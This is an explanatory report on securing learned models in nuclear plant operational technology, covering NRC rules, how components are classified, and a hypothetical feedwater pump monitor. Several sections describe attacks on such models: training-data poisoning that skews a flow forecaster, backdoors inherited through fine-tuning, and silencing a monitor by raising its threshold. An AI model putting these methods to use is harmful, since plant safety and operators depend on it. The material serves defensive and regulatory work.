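# Cybersecurity of AI in the control systems of nuclear plants: patching, intrusion detection and updating learned models

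## Control systems and learned models in a nuclear plant

A nuclear power plant depends on computers to read its instruments, regulate its pumps and valves, and shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, while information technology (IT) means the office systems that handle email, payroll and documents. Plants isolate their OT, patch it under tight control, watch it for intruders and review every change. These practices were designed for ordinary software, which follows rules that someone wrote by hand. Some plant software now contains a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers or examples derived from data. The same practices apply to learned models, but some fit them poorly, especially when a model has to change.

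### OT and IT

Operational technology (OT) and office computing differ first in what a failure can do. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes OT as controlling physical systems that can harm people or property. An office that loses a server for an hour loses roughly an hour's work, but a plant that loses the controller for its feedwater, the water it boils to drive the turbine, may have to shut down the reactor. OT engineers therefore put safety and availability first, and confidentiality, often the main concern in an office, usually comes after them.

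They also differ in age. Many reactors now running started up in the 1970s and 1980s, and control equipment stays in service for decades, sometimes outlasting its manufacturer. Changes to this equipment are also slow, because many require a shutdown and most US reactors stop for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months. On an 18-month cycle, a flaw found a month after an outage can remain for about 17 months, although equipment with a redundant backup may be serviced sooner. An office laptop would receive more than a dozen monthly updates in that time.

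In 2019 intruders got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant. Isolation protected the operational control systems, as NDTV recounted in June 2026. One case is weak evidence that isolation works in general, but it explains why one of the first things engineers ask about a computer is which network it is on.

### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model is the usual way to sort industrial computers into levels, from 0 at the machinery to 5 at head office. CISA's version covers all kinds of critical infrastructure. The third column of the table below applies it to a pressurised water reactor, whose heat boils feedwater in large heat exchangers called steam generators.

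| Level | What sits there | Nuclear example | AI uses in CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A pressure transmitter on a feedwater line; the motor that moves a valve | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that adjusts feedwater flow to hold the water level in a steam generator | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot local anomalies |
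| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screens on which operators watch and adjust the feedwater system | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The plant computer and its historian, a database of past sensor readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 | Site business network | Work orders, procedures, engineering drawings | Language models and AI agents for office work; analysis of OT and IT data together |
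| 5 | Corporate network | Planning and purchasing for all the owner's plants | As at level 4 |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) at levels 4 and 5, though the language models may use data exported from the OT network.

A Purdue level marks a computer's place in the network, but two computers at the same level can differ greatly in importance. Suppose a feedwater pump weakens and the water in a steam generator begins to fall. The ordinary control system responds first by opening a valve further. If the water still falls past a fixed limit, the protection system shuts down the reactor and starts backup pumps. Monitoring systems record and display the decline but do not act on it. The business systems hold the work order for the repair. Control and protection both rely on level 0 sensors and level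 1 logic, but designers keep protection simpler, separate and redundant because it must work when control fails.

Reactor protection is already automatic, but it does not learn. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. A footnote in the plan classes reactor protection as automation because it acts when a measurement crosses a limit that people set in advance. In an autonomous system, according to the same footnote, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. An engineer can check a fixed limit against a safety calculation, but when the limit comes from training, there is no single number to check.

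### What a learned model consists of

An engineer might set an ordinary pump alarm to warn if the bearing passes 90 °C. A learned model instead learns from records of the healthy pump how its measurements vary together. It might then flag a bearing at 80 °C, below the fixed limit, because the pump is running slowly and the bearing should be cooler at that speed.

NRC researchers built a system of this kind to learn what it could and could not do. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor*, recirculation pumps, worked on a full-scope training simulator. They ran it at steady full power for about four hours and recorded 14,878 time steps, one a second. From 46 recorded quantities they picked seven: reactor power, plus the flow and two seal pressures for each of two pumps. They then trained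 an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. Having practised only on normal operation, such a network rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The measure of badness is the mean squared error,

error = (1/n) × Σ (measured value − rebuilt value)²,

taken over the n readings in a short window of time. The difference inside the brackets is a residual, the gap between what a sensor measured and what the model predicted for it. A large error means that something has departed from the pattern in the training data.

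A second network identified the type of fault. The researchers trained it on simulations of six malfunctions, such as a failed seal or a runaway pump, at 500 severities each. Together, the two models were good at detecting when a fault began and identifying which of the six it was. Performance dropped when the researchers tested a leaking heat exchanger tube, which was not one of the six. They traced the weakness to the seven inputs, which did not carry enough information about that kind of leak, so there was no bug in the code for a patch to correct.

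This makes it easier to see what belongs to an AI component, meaning a learned model together with everything it needs to run:

- **Code.** Someone wrote the program that prepares the readings, runs the network and reports the result.
- **Libraries.** The code calls on general-purpose software from outside suppliers, which has flaws and patches of its own.
- **Learned parameters.** These are the numbers that training produced. They determine most of the model's behaviour, and nobody can read them as one reads a rule.
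- **Training data.** The autoencoder's came to about 104,000 readings (14,878 time steps of seven quantities). The data need not be present when the model runs, but its gaps and errors persist in the parameters.
- **Live data feed.** The model needs the same quantities in service, in the same units and order, from sensors that still work.
- **Alarm threshold.** This is the error at which the system alerts someone. Staff can move it without touching a single learned parameter and change which faults they hear about.

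Plants struggle with training data. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Cloud-based Applications Enabling a Scalable Risk-informed Predictive Maintenance Strategy*, point out that engineers built the data systems of today's plants without machine learning in mind, so the records are scattered, incomplete and full of errors. They estimate that collecting, cleaning and organising data takes about 45% of development time. A simulator avoids these problems, which is one reason to read the pump results only as a demonstration of feasibility. The simulated reactor also held steady at 98.8% power, give or take half a percent. A real pump wears, goes through summers and winters and gets new parts, and the resulting drift can make a model less accurate than it was in testing.

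The detection threshold gets less attention than it deserves. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock safety review of an AI monitor for a sodium purification system, staged by two US national laboratories and the NRC. Recurring questions included how to set the threshold and how to decide when the model needs recalibrating.

### Where plants use AI in 2025 and 2026

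Håkansson and Blackett (2025) trace machine learning applications in nuclear plants back to the 1990s in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish regulator. Most of these applications were tailored to one narrow scenario, whereas the fast growth since 2024 has come from language models that search documents.

In October 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had had the chance to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had taken it. The uses described in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) are mostly paperwork, such as helping staff file reports with the government or find out how someone solved a problem years ago. One such tool is Atomic Canyon's assistant NIVA, which answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and records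 of past events. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A sister product connects to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Such tools need no live sensor and no route to a controller, so they belong on the business network, at levels 4 and 5, though a wrong answer from one could still mislead an engineer.

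Condition monitoring, the use that touches OT data, means judging the health of equipment from measurements taken while it runs. It does not always involve a learned model. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, includes methods ranging from simple thresholds to machine learning and digital twins (virtual copies of equipment). A claim that a plant has "advanced condition monitoring" is therefore little evidence that it uses AI.

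At that meeting, in May 2026, the supplier Curtiss-Wright presented pattern-recognition software whose alarm thresholds change with operating conditions, so it can warn earlier than a fixed limit would. In one case from a power plant, a bearing's oil temperature rose by about 20 °F. The control system's display showed an oil pump running, but the pump had tripped without raising an alarm. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) reports that most of the software's alarms come from bad or unreliable instruments. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, described an anomaly detector tested on real plant data. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one central location.

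It is hard to determine how many reactors run learned models on OT data. The industry's trade body gave only a rough picture in September 2025, when *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) reported hundreds of use cases across all plant departments, with people checking the output and making the decisions. Many of those uses fall outside NRC requirements, as Walker and colleagues expected. They reasoned that plants would start with models that monitor equipment with no safety role, because such models need little or no approval.

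The division between document tools and sensor tools may not last. Idaho National Laboratory's presentation at the May 2026 meeting also covered models that take in sensor readings, logs and written reports together. A plant using such a model would have to bring its OT and office data together in one place and decide where that should be.

### AI in control and protection

According to IEEE Spectrum, the language models now in US plants "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to remain in charge of plant operation for a very long time. The trade body's and suppliers' presentations also describe models that advise people, and none describes a learned model that moves a valve or trips a reactor at a commercial plant.

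Research has gone somewhat further. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that in September 2026 engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a US first. The result concerns remote automation, which a controller with fixed rules can also achieve. There is also ambition to operate advanced reactors autonomously, which was the subject of a 2025 talk in the programme of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

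The NRC's plan rates AI autonomy on a scale from level 0 (no AI) to level 4 (an algorithm runs the plant without human oversight). At level 1, the AI offers insight that would not affect safety, security or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At level 3, the AI makes decisions and acts on them under human supervision. The NRC expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny, but the detailed guidance is unfinished. In September 2025, an NRC working group was still considering whether to write guidance on fail-safe design for AI in safety systems (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*).

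Learned models may affect safety equipment even if they don't operate it. Plants must regularly test safety-related pumps and valves to show that they would work when needed. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined for the NRC how condition monitoring, including machine learning, could meet that requirement. A model's output would then count as evidence that a safety pump works, and a wrong output could leave a bad pump in service.

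### A hypothetical pump monitor

A simpler case is enough to follow the security questions through. The system is hypothetical, and its numbers are for illustration only.

A feedwater pump at a pressurised water reactor has 40 sensors that measure quantities such as flow, pressure, vibration, bearing temperature and motor current. Once a minute, a learned model takes the latest readings from the historian at Purdue level 3, predicts each reading from the others, and combines the prediction errors into one assessment of whether the pump looks normal or should be inspected. It makes 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 assessments a year. If only one in a thousand were a false alarm, maintenance staff would have about 526 false alarms a year to investigate, or ten a week.

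The model is locked, meaning it does not change in service until staff install a new version. It only advises maintenance staff. It cannot start, slow or stop the pump, and it sends no signals to the control or protection systems. If staff switch it off, they go back to fixed alarms and periodic inspections.

The plant could run this system on a copy of the data outside a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data leave a protected network but physically prevents anything from returning. The system's autonomy level depends on whether bad advice about the pump could affect safety. That also partly determines whether the system counts as a critical digital asset under US security rules, which give special protection to devices whose compromise could harm a safety, security or emergency preparedness function.

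## Deciding which security rules apply to an AI component

Two plants could run identical pump monitors and have to protect them very differently, because the security rules depend on what a plant uses a computer for. To classify an AI component, engineers work through four steps:

1. Identify the function that the component supports, such as supplying feedwater or planning repairs.
2. Work out what could happen if someone tampered with the component, or if it gave a wrong answer on its own.
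3. Decide whether those consequences make it a critical digital asset.
4. Assign a level of protection and the security controls that go with it, such as limits on who can log in.

The second step considers what an attacker could do together with what a fault could do. Plants usually separate these questions, leaving the first to security staff and the second to safety engineers. With a learned model, an attack and a fault may have the same result. If the model classifies a failing pump as healthy, the bearing wears out whether an intruder altered the model or its training data lacked that kind of failure.

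### The US rule for existing plants

The main US rule is 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR), which the NRC issued in 2009. It requires a plant to protect computers and networks that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness, along with support systems whose compromise would harm any of those functions. The cyberattacks it covers include altering or exposing data or software, blocking access to them, and disrupting equipment. The plant must identify the assets that need this protection, called critical digital assets.

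The rule makes no special provision for AI, so it applies to a learned model as it does to any other software. It requires the plant to protect the integrity of both data and software, so it covers a model's learned parameters whether they are classed as one or the other.

The rule also covers assets whose effects are indirect. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade body, asked the NRC to limit the rule to fewer assets, starting with those that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC explained its refusal in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

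The rule can apply to the feedwater pump even though the pump is not part of the reactor. In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the rule covers the "balance of plant", the equipment that turns the reactor's heat into electricity, wherever that equipment has a bearing on radiological safety. The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide for newer plants, recounts this decision and repeats the agency's definition of an "adverse impact". The definition includes the loss of a function and a reduction in reliability. It excludes cases where a compromised support system only causes a safety system to act as designed, without radiological sabotage. For instance, if a false signal shut the reactor down cleanly, the plant's operator could argue that there was no adverse impact.

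### How plants apply the rule

Each plant writes its own cybersecurity plan, which the NRC must approve. Plants typically start from published guidance, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). They can use either the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or NEI 08-09, a standard plan from the nuclear industry's trade body.

Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply, and plants may use another if they can justify it. The current version, Revision 1 from 2023, clarifies how to layer defences and adds lessons from inspections and from cyberattacks in the US and abroad. The draft of that revision, the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, referred plants to industry papers for identifying critical digital assets, so some of the practical detail comes from the industry. For the fourth step, the guide describes network levels in which level 4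 has the strictest protection. This is easy to misread because level 4 in the Purdue model is the ordinary business network.

The NRC approves the plan but not each classification. A plant keeps its detailed procedures and analyses on site, where inspectors can examine them. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported a change in the frequency of those inspections from every two years to every three. A plant could therefore run an AI component for almost three years before an inspector looked at how the plant had classified it.

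Revision 7 of NEI 08-09 sets clearer expectations for vulnerability management, wireless equipment and layered defences. The NRC has approved it for plants that choose to adopt it, according to InfraShield (2026), a cybersecurity supplier that attended an industry workshop on the change. Staff from early adopters, including the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, described its effects on cost and efficiency. Some of the projected savings come from aggressively cutting the list of critical digital assets. This could matter a good deal for AI, since a monitoring tool that only gives advice is an obvious candidate for removal.

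The same workshop included a presentation on a borderline device of this kind. Staff at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas have to check about 170 places in the piping for pockets of gas, which takes roughly 200 climbs a year. The plant put wireless ultrasonic monitors at 50 of these places and, after an evaluation, classed the monitors as not critical. This is an encouraging but limited precedent for the pump monitor. Staff can check a gas reading by climbing up and measuring again, whereas a model's judgement that a pump is healthy may be hard to confirm without opening the pump.

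### Newer plants and proposed changes

Developers of new US reactors can use a separate licensing route called Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. A Part 53 plant may follow either 10 CFR 73.54 or a newer cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110.

The newer rule starts from the harm that an attack could do. Under the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a plant must guard against losing the functions that prevent a release of radioactive material above a set dose limit offsite. It must also guard against losing the digital security functions it needs for physical protection, such as those that keep intruders out. The plant matches its protection to the size of the possible harm.

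In its guide to this rule, Regulatory Guide 5.96, the NRC divides the analysis into three tiers. Engineers first ask whether the plant's design and physical security already prevent both consequences. If so, they can stop. If not, they examine how an attacker could reach each important function and whether measures such as a ban on wireless equipment or a one-way gateway would block that route. They then choose detailed controls for individual systems, but only for the routes that remain. A pump monitor might need no analysis beyond the first tier if the reactor can cool itself without pumps, while the same monitor at an older plant would need more.

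The guide also warns that an analogue instrument, which has no software, can be attacked indirectly through the digital tool used to calibrate it. Someone who compromised that tool through its supplier could leave the instrument miscalibrated without reaching it over a network. Training sets a model's parameters much as calibration sets an instrument, so the analysis should include the computer that trains the model, even if it is in a supplier's office.

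The guide came out in March 2026 and is already under revision. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026), issued that June, is not yet a final staff position. It accompanies a wider proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which would change the rules for existing plants as well:

- Plants would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection, where the 2009 rule asks for "high assurance". The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice.
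- A second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would drop about 19% of its controls and let plants take credit for good practices they already follow.
- Applicants for new reactors under the older licensing routes could choose the consequence-based rule.
- The separate requirement to notify the NRC of cyber events would go, and plants would report such events through the general safety and security channels. No plant has ever made a notification under the separate requirement.

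The proposal was probably still pending in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives 23 November 2026 as the order's deadline for final rules. Anyone classifying a component at the end of 2026 should check which version of the rules applies.

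### Graded and outcome-based approaches

Under 10 CFR 73.54, the first decision is whether an asset needs protection at all. International guidance relies more on degrees of protection. In Nuclear Security Series 17-T, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises plants to assign each function to a security level according to the harm that its compromise could cause. The agency's example has five levels, with level 1 the strictest. Systems with similar needs can then share a zone with common protections.

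IEC 62645, an international standard for nuclear control and electrical systems, has three security degrees, S1 to S3, with S1 the strictest. A system's degree depends on the worst effect a successful attack on it could have on safety or on the plant's performance. The degree therefore takes into account an attack that would stop the plant from producing electricity for a week, even if it posed no danger to the public.

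The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out the security outcomes it expects, and each operator has to explain and justify how it will achieve them. An operator can therefore propose protections that suit a learned model without waiting for an AI checklist. But it needs good evidence of how the component can fail, which is often the hardest thing to get for a learned model.

Grading suits advisory AI better than a yes-or-no test does, because a plant can give an intermediate grade to a component that matters a little. But the grade's accuracy depends on the estimate of consequences behind it, and the consequences of AI that advises people can be indirect.

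### Sorting AI by significance and autonomy

The Canadian, UK and US regulators tackled this problem together in CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how far the AI acts on its own, which produces four regions:

| | AI assists people's decisions | AI decides, with or without supervision |
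|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control or protection |
| **Failure would have little or no direct effect** | Region 1: the most freedom in deployment | Region 2: less time for people to step in |

In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output, but an unnoticed error could still do serious harm, so the regulators want a robust way to verify it. In region 4, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

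The regulators' most useful example, from the bottom row, shows how software that is not a safety system can still increase the demands on safety systems. An AI system analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine and determines whether some maintenance can be cut. If it cuts too much, the turbine trips more often, and some of those trips shut down the reactor. Each shutdown calls on the reactor's safety systems, and a plant should not use those more often than necessary.

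The three regulators present the scheme as one way to think about risk but give no method for quantifying it, and the document is neither a requirement nor official guidance. Whoever draws the chart must also judge how much a failure would matter, which is the most difficult part. Still, the scheme prompts people to consider autonomy, which 10 CFR 73.54 does not mention.

### What the existing guidance lacks

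In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules and guides could cope with AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, examined more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification. The report nevertheless identified potential gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven. They fall into eight categories, which Lamb, in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, and Dennis both list:

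- manual actions, where a guide assumes that a person does the work;
- special computations;
- testing before and during a plant's start-up, which may leave out AI;
- habitability, meaning fit working conditions for people, at a plant that runs autonomously;
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting;
- software for critical applications;
- support for radiation safety;
- miscellaneous matters, including training and human factors.

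Two of these directly affect the pump monitor. A guide written for pumps that technicians inspect may contain nothing useful about a model whose output indicates that no inspection is needed. A periodic test designed for fixed software may miss drift.

By September 2025 the NRC's working group on these gaps had compared nine ways to fill them. Dennis reported that the group preferred five: a technical report (NUREG), a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for NRC staff, or one regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. It was less supportive of revising the existing guides one by one, relying on standards from professional societies, starting a new rulemaking, or changing nothing. The group recommended that each technical area choose its own format, since a desk guide might help an inspector but would be little use to someone writing a cybersecurity plan. Although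 the framework is "generally sufficient", it has a significant weakness: the group acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both have trouble telling whether an application is complete.

Work on the cybersecurity of AI in nuclear plants was still at an early stage in May 2026, when the NRC advertised for a contractor to study it. According to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*, the contractor would list how plants use or plan to use AI, analyse the cybersecurity risks, and compare them with Regulatory Guide 5.71 to find what the guide doesn't cover. It would also draft a framework for assessing AI systems. The NRC reserved the contract for a small business and capped it at $250,000, a modest sum for work meant to support future regulation. It is unclear whether the agency has awarded the contract.

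Anyone looking for the results will need to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", or SI. The NRC has been replacing the first term with the second on its website since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so a page about "SI" may concern something as simple as a model that monitors a pump.

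### Classifying the pump monitor twice

Suppose first that the hypothetical monitor only gives advice. The plant keeps its fixed alarms and inspects the pump every three months whatever the model reports. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection. A false "normal" deprives the plant of an early warning, but the alarms and inspections can still catch the fault. The model belongs in region 1, and the plant has a good case that it is not a critical digital asset.

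That case depends on two conditions. First, an intruder who took over the monitor must not be able to use it to reach the pump's controls, which is why the one-way gateway matters. Second, staff must keep inspecting the pump. If the model gives good advice for a year and people begin to skip inspections, the plant has given the model more authority without reclassifying it.

Now suppose the plant lets the model postpone an inspection when the pump looks normal. The code, parameters and network connections are unchanged. Suppose also that a bearing fault starts just after an inspection and would destroy the pump in five months. On the old schedule, staff would find the fault at three months. If the model misses it and postpones that inspection by three months, the pump fails a month before anyone looks at it. The loss of feedwater may then shut down the reactor, much as in the regulators'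 turbine example.

This version belongs in region 2 because the model now makes a decision with an indirect effect on safety. If the pump were a safety pump, the model would be in region 4, or in region 3 if an engineer properly checked each decision.

Whether the second version is a critical digital asset is debatable. The licensee could argue that the reactor shut down as designed, which is not an adverse impact under the NRC's definition. But that definition includes reduced reliability, and the pump has become less reliable. The commissioners also deliberately brought this part of the plant under the rule. A cautious licensee would treat the model as critical, at least until the NRC gives clearer guidance.

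The decision affects every later version of the model. Under 10 CFR 73.54, a plant must evaluate a change to a critical digital asset before making it, and must keep superseded records for at least three years. If the model is classified as a critical digital asset, retraining it would count as such a change. The plant would have to do this evaluation in addition to any safety review under 10 CFR 50.59, which sets out which plant changes need the NRC's prior approval. The plant could avoid much of this by limiting the model's authority. For example, it might let the model bring inspections forward but never delay them, so that inspections would still follow the three-month schedule if the model wrongly reported "normal".

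## Limiting how an AI component can be attacked and what it can affect

A pump monitor that is allowed to bring inspections forward but never to delay them can do only limited harm, even if an attacker controls it. The plant also has to make the monitor hard to attack, which takes more work than for ordinary software because an AI component depends on data as well as code. An attacker might corrupt the data that a model learns from (poisoning) or feed the finished model inputs that lead to a wrong answer (evasion). Attackers might also get in through the model file, the supplier or the software libraries.

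### The joint guidance of December 2025

The broadest official advice on these risks is the joint guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should know its particular risks, how to develop it securely and how to check its output by other means.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An owner should first ask whether an established technology would do, then look at data security, the supplier's role and the fit with older equipment.
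3. Set up governance and assurance. The owner decides who is responsible for what, tests the system away from the live plant first, and audits it.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. People monitor the system, and the plant can carry on without it.

Fixed alarms already protect the feedwater pump, so under this guidance a learned model would have to give earlier warnings to be worth adding. CISA gives a similar example, in which the owner of a fictional generator wants 30 days' notice of failures and 25% less downtime. Targets like these let the owner judge later whether the model was worth having.

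CISA gives its firmest warning about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can produce plausible but false information. Their developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, which makes tests hard to repeat.

The guidance is voluntary, and because it covers all critical infrastructure, it has little nuclear detail. The IAEA may provide some, as it has started a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*.

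### Which attacks did the most damage in tests

In *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, Spirito and Lamb (2023) compared attacks at different points. Working for Idaho National Laboratory, they used a simulated pressurised water reactor and a prototype autonomous control system. One model was used to detect malfunctions from 70 plant measurements, another classified whether a steam generator was running steadily, and a third forecast the flows through it. The researchers built each model once by hand and once with software that chooses and tunes models automatically. They assumed the attacker was an insider who could reach the control system's internal network during an outage.

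When Spirito and Lamb falsified one quantity in the training data, the feedwater flow to a steam generator, the first two models hardly changed, but the forecaster became much less accurate. While reactor power was changing, its average error rose from 0.20 to 5.02 in the hand-built version and from 0.014 to 7.18 in the automatic one, which overestimated the flow by about 210 kg/s. A controller could therefore act on a false forecast and overfill the steam generator or let it run dry, while the malfunction detector showed nothing unusual. Spirito and Lamb expected relief valves, injection systems and a second steam generator to compensate. They thought the most plausible and best outcome was a shutdown followed by an investigation.

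They ranked false live data as the greatest risk, because feeding it in takes relatively little skill and could trip the reactor unnecessarily. Poisoned training data came second and tampering with the model itself came last, partly because retraining tends to overwrite an attacker's changes. That reason doesn't apply to the pump monitor, because its model is locked and a tampered file would stay in use until staff installed the next version, perhaps a year later.

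The rankings are judgements and don't always match the measurements. Poisoning increased the automatic forecaster's error far more than the hand-built one's, yet the researchers rated poisoning as high-risk only for the hand-built models. They reasoned that safety systems would shut down the reactor before serious damage. The journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, concludes that neither way of building models is inherently more secure. The results seem to support this, but tests on one simulated plant can't prove it.

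An attacker could also target hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks* (Spirito, Zhang and Hossain, 2023) proposes responding to this kind of tampering with a controller that adapts when certain events occur. Spirito reports in *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security* that the controller worked in simulation.

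### Sending data out of the plant

The pump monitor needs new readings every minute. CISA recommends a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the OT network. If the monitor logged in to the historian to fetch the readings, it would need a standing connection into that network, and an intruder who took over the monitor could use the same connection.

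A one-way gateway enforces this with hardware. In a common design, a transmitter on the plant side sends light along a fibre to a receiver outside. The plant side has no receiver and the outside has no transmitter, so no data can come back through the gateway, whatever the software does. This complicates data transfer slightly, because ordinary network protocols require the receiver to confirm what it gets. Software on each side has to work around the missing replies, and the receiver can't request lost data again. If the sender numbers its messages, the monitor can detect a gap and report that it has no current data.

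The gateway blocks commands from outside, but it still passes on false sensor readings. People also provide ways around it. Maintenance staff act on the monitor's advice, so a false "normal" can still affect the pump. If the plant runs the model behind the gateway, someone has to carry in each new version, typically on removable media that staff first scan at a separate station.

### Training the model separately

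Poisoning is hard to notice because the finished model may pass its tests. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) describes how someone could alter sensor logs or a supplier's maintenance records before training, so that a model learns to treat the early signs of a fault as normal. The model then keeps making that mistake until someone replaces it, whereas a false reading in service affects one assessment.

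The main defence is a separate training environment, a set of computers that holds the training data, builds the model and has no connection to the live monitor. Only a few people can change the data, and the system logs every change. Staff also keep a read-only copy of the data used to build each version of the model, so that they can rebuild a suspect version and compare it with the original.

A separate environment protects the data only after it arrives. If the readings were already false when the historian stored them, or if an authorised person alters them, the model will still learn from bad data, so someone has to check the data before each retraining. The tools for checking it are immature. *Evaluation of Digital Twin Modeling and Simulation* (Hahn, deCastro and colleagues, 2023), a Sandia National Laboratories study, describes methods for detecting altered data as even newer than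 the AI they would protect.

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in its input. Ordinary test data is unlikely to contain that pattern. Large models are expensive to train, so suppliers often take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with a smaller amount of specialised data. A plant may therefore inherit a backdoor from a company it has never dealt with. El-Khatib and Madani warn that fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a backdoor. The pump monitor is small enough to train from scratch on the plant's own records, and the plant should probably insist on that.

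### Checking the model file and its supplier

Once a model has passed its tests, the plant needs to confirm that it is installing the file it tested. The training team can compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and sign it with a secret key. The plant then checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the model. The signed package should include the alarm threshold, the hyperparameters and the input order as well as the learned parameters. Otherwise someone could silence the monitor by raising the threshold without invalidating the signature. The plant should also require a file format that holds only data, because files in some common formats can run code when opened.

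A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is sound. An attacker who has stolen the key can also forge signatures. Yockey (2023) suggests also backing up saved model files and comparing them between training sessions. If the model is locked, any difference is a sign of trouble. After retraining, though, nearly every parameter will have changed, so comparing files can't distinguish tampering from learning.

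Much of the software in an AI component comes from outside. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product and their versions, so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, the plant can look up whether it uses that library. CISA advises owners to ask for an SBOM and to settle several other points with the supplier:

- where the supplier hosts its models;
- whether it may train on the plant's data, and where it will store that data;
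- how it will warn the plant if it finds that the AI can give improper advice;
- when the plant can switch AI features off.

Control over AI features matters because some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work. A plant could buy a replacement controller without realizing that it contains an AI model.

CISA's minimum contents for an SBOM are the same for AI as for any other software. A complete SBOM could therefore list every library but omit the training data and the base model, so the plant should ask about both separately. Even a full list does not show that the components are safe. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, which drew on a workshop of 23 experts, Lackner and Zarka (2025) link AI's new supply-chain weaknesses to its reliance on training data and the difficulty of understanding its calculations. They point out that even when users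 have access to a model's parameters, as with an open-weight model, they gain little insight into how it works.

### False and misleading inputs

An attacker can feed the model false readings by tampering with a sensor, replacing it or altering its data on the way to the model. Network controls don't prevent someone from physically swapping a sensor, so the plant also needs locks, seals and independent measurements. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. At the feedwater pump, a technician could make this check in a few minutes with a handheld vibration meter.

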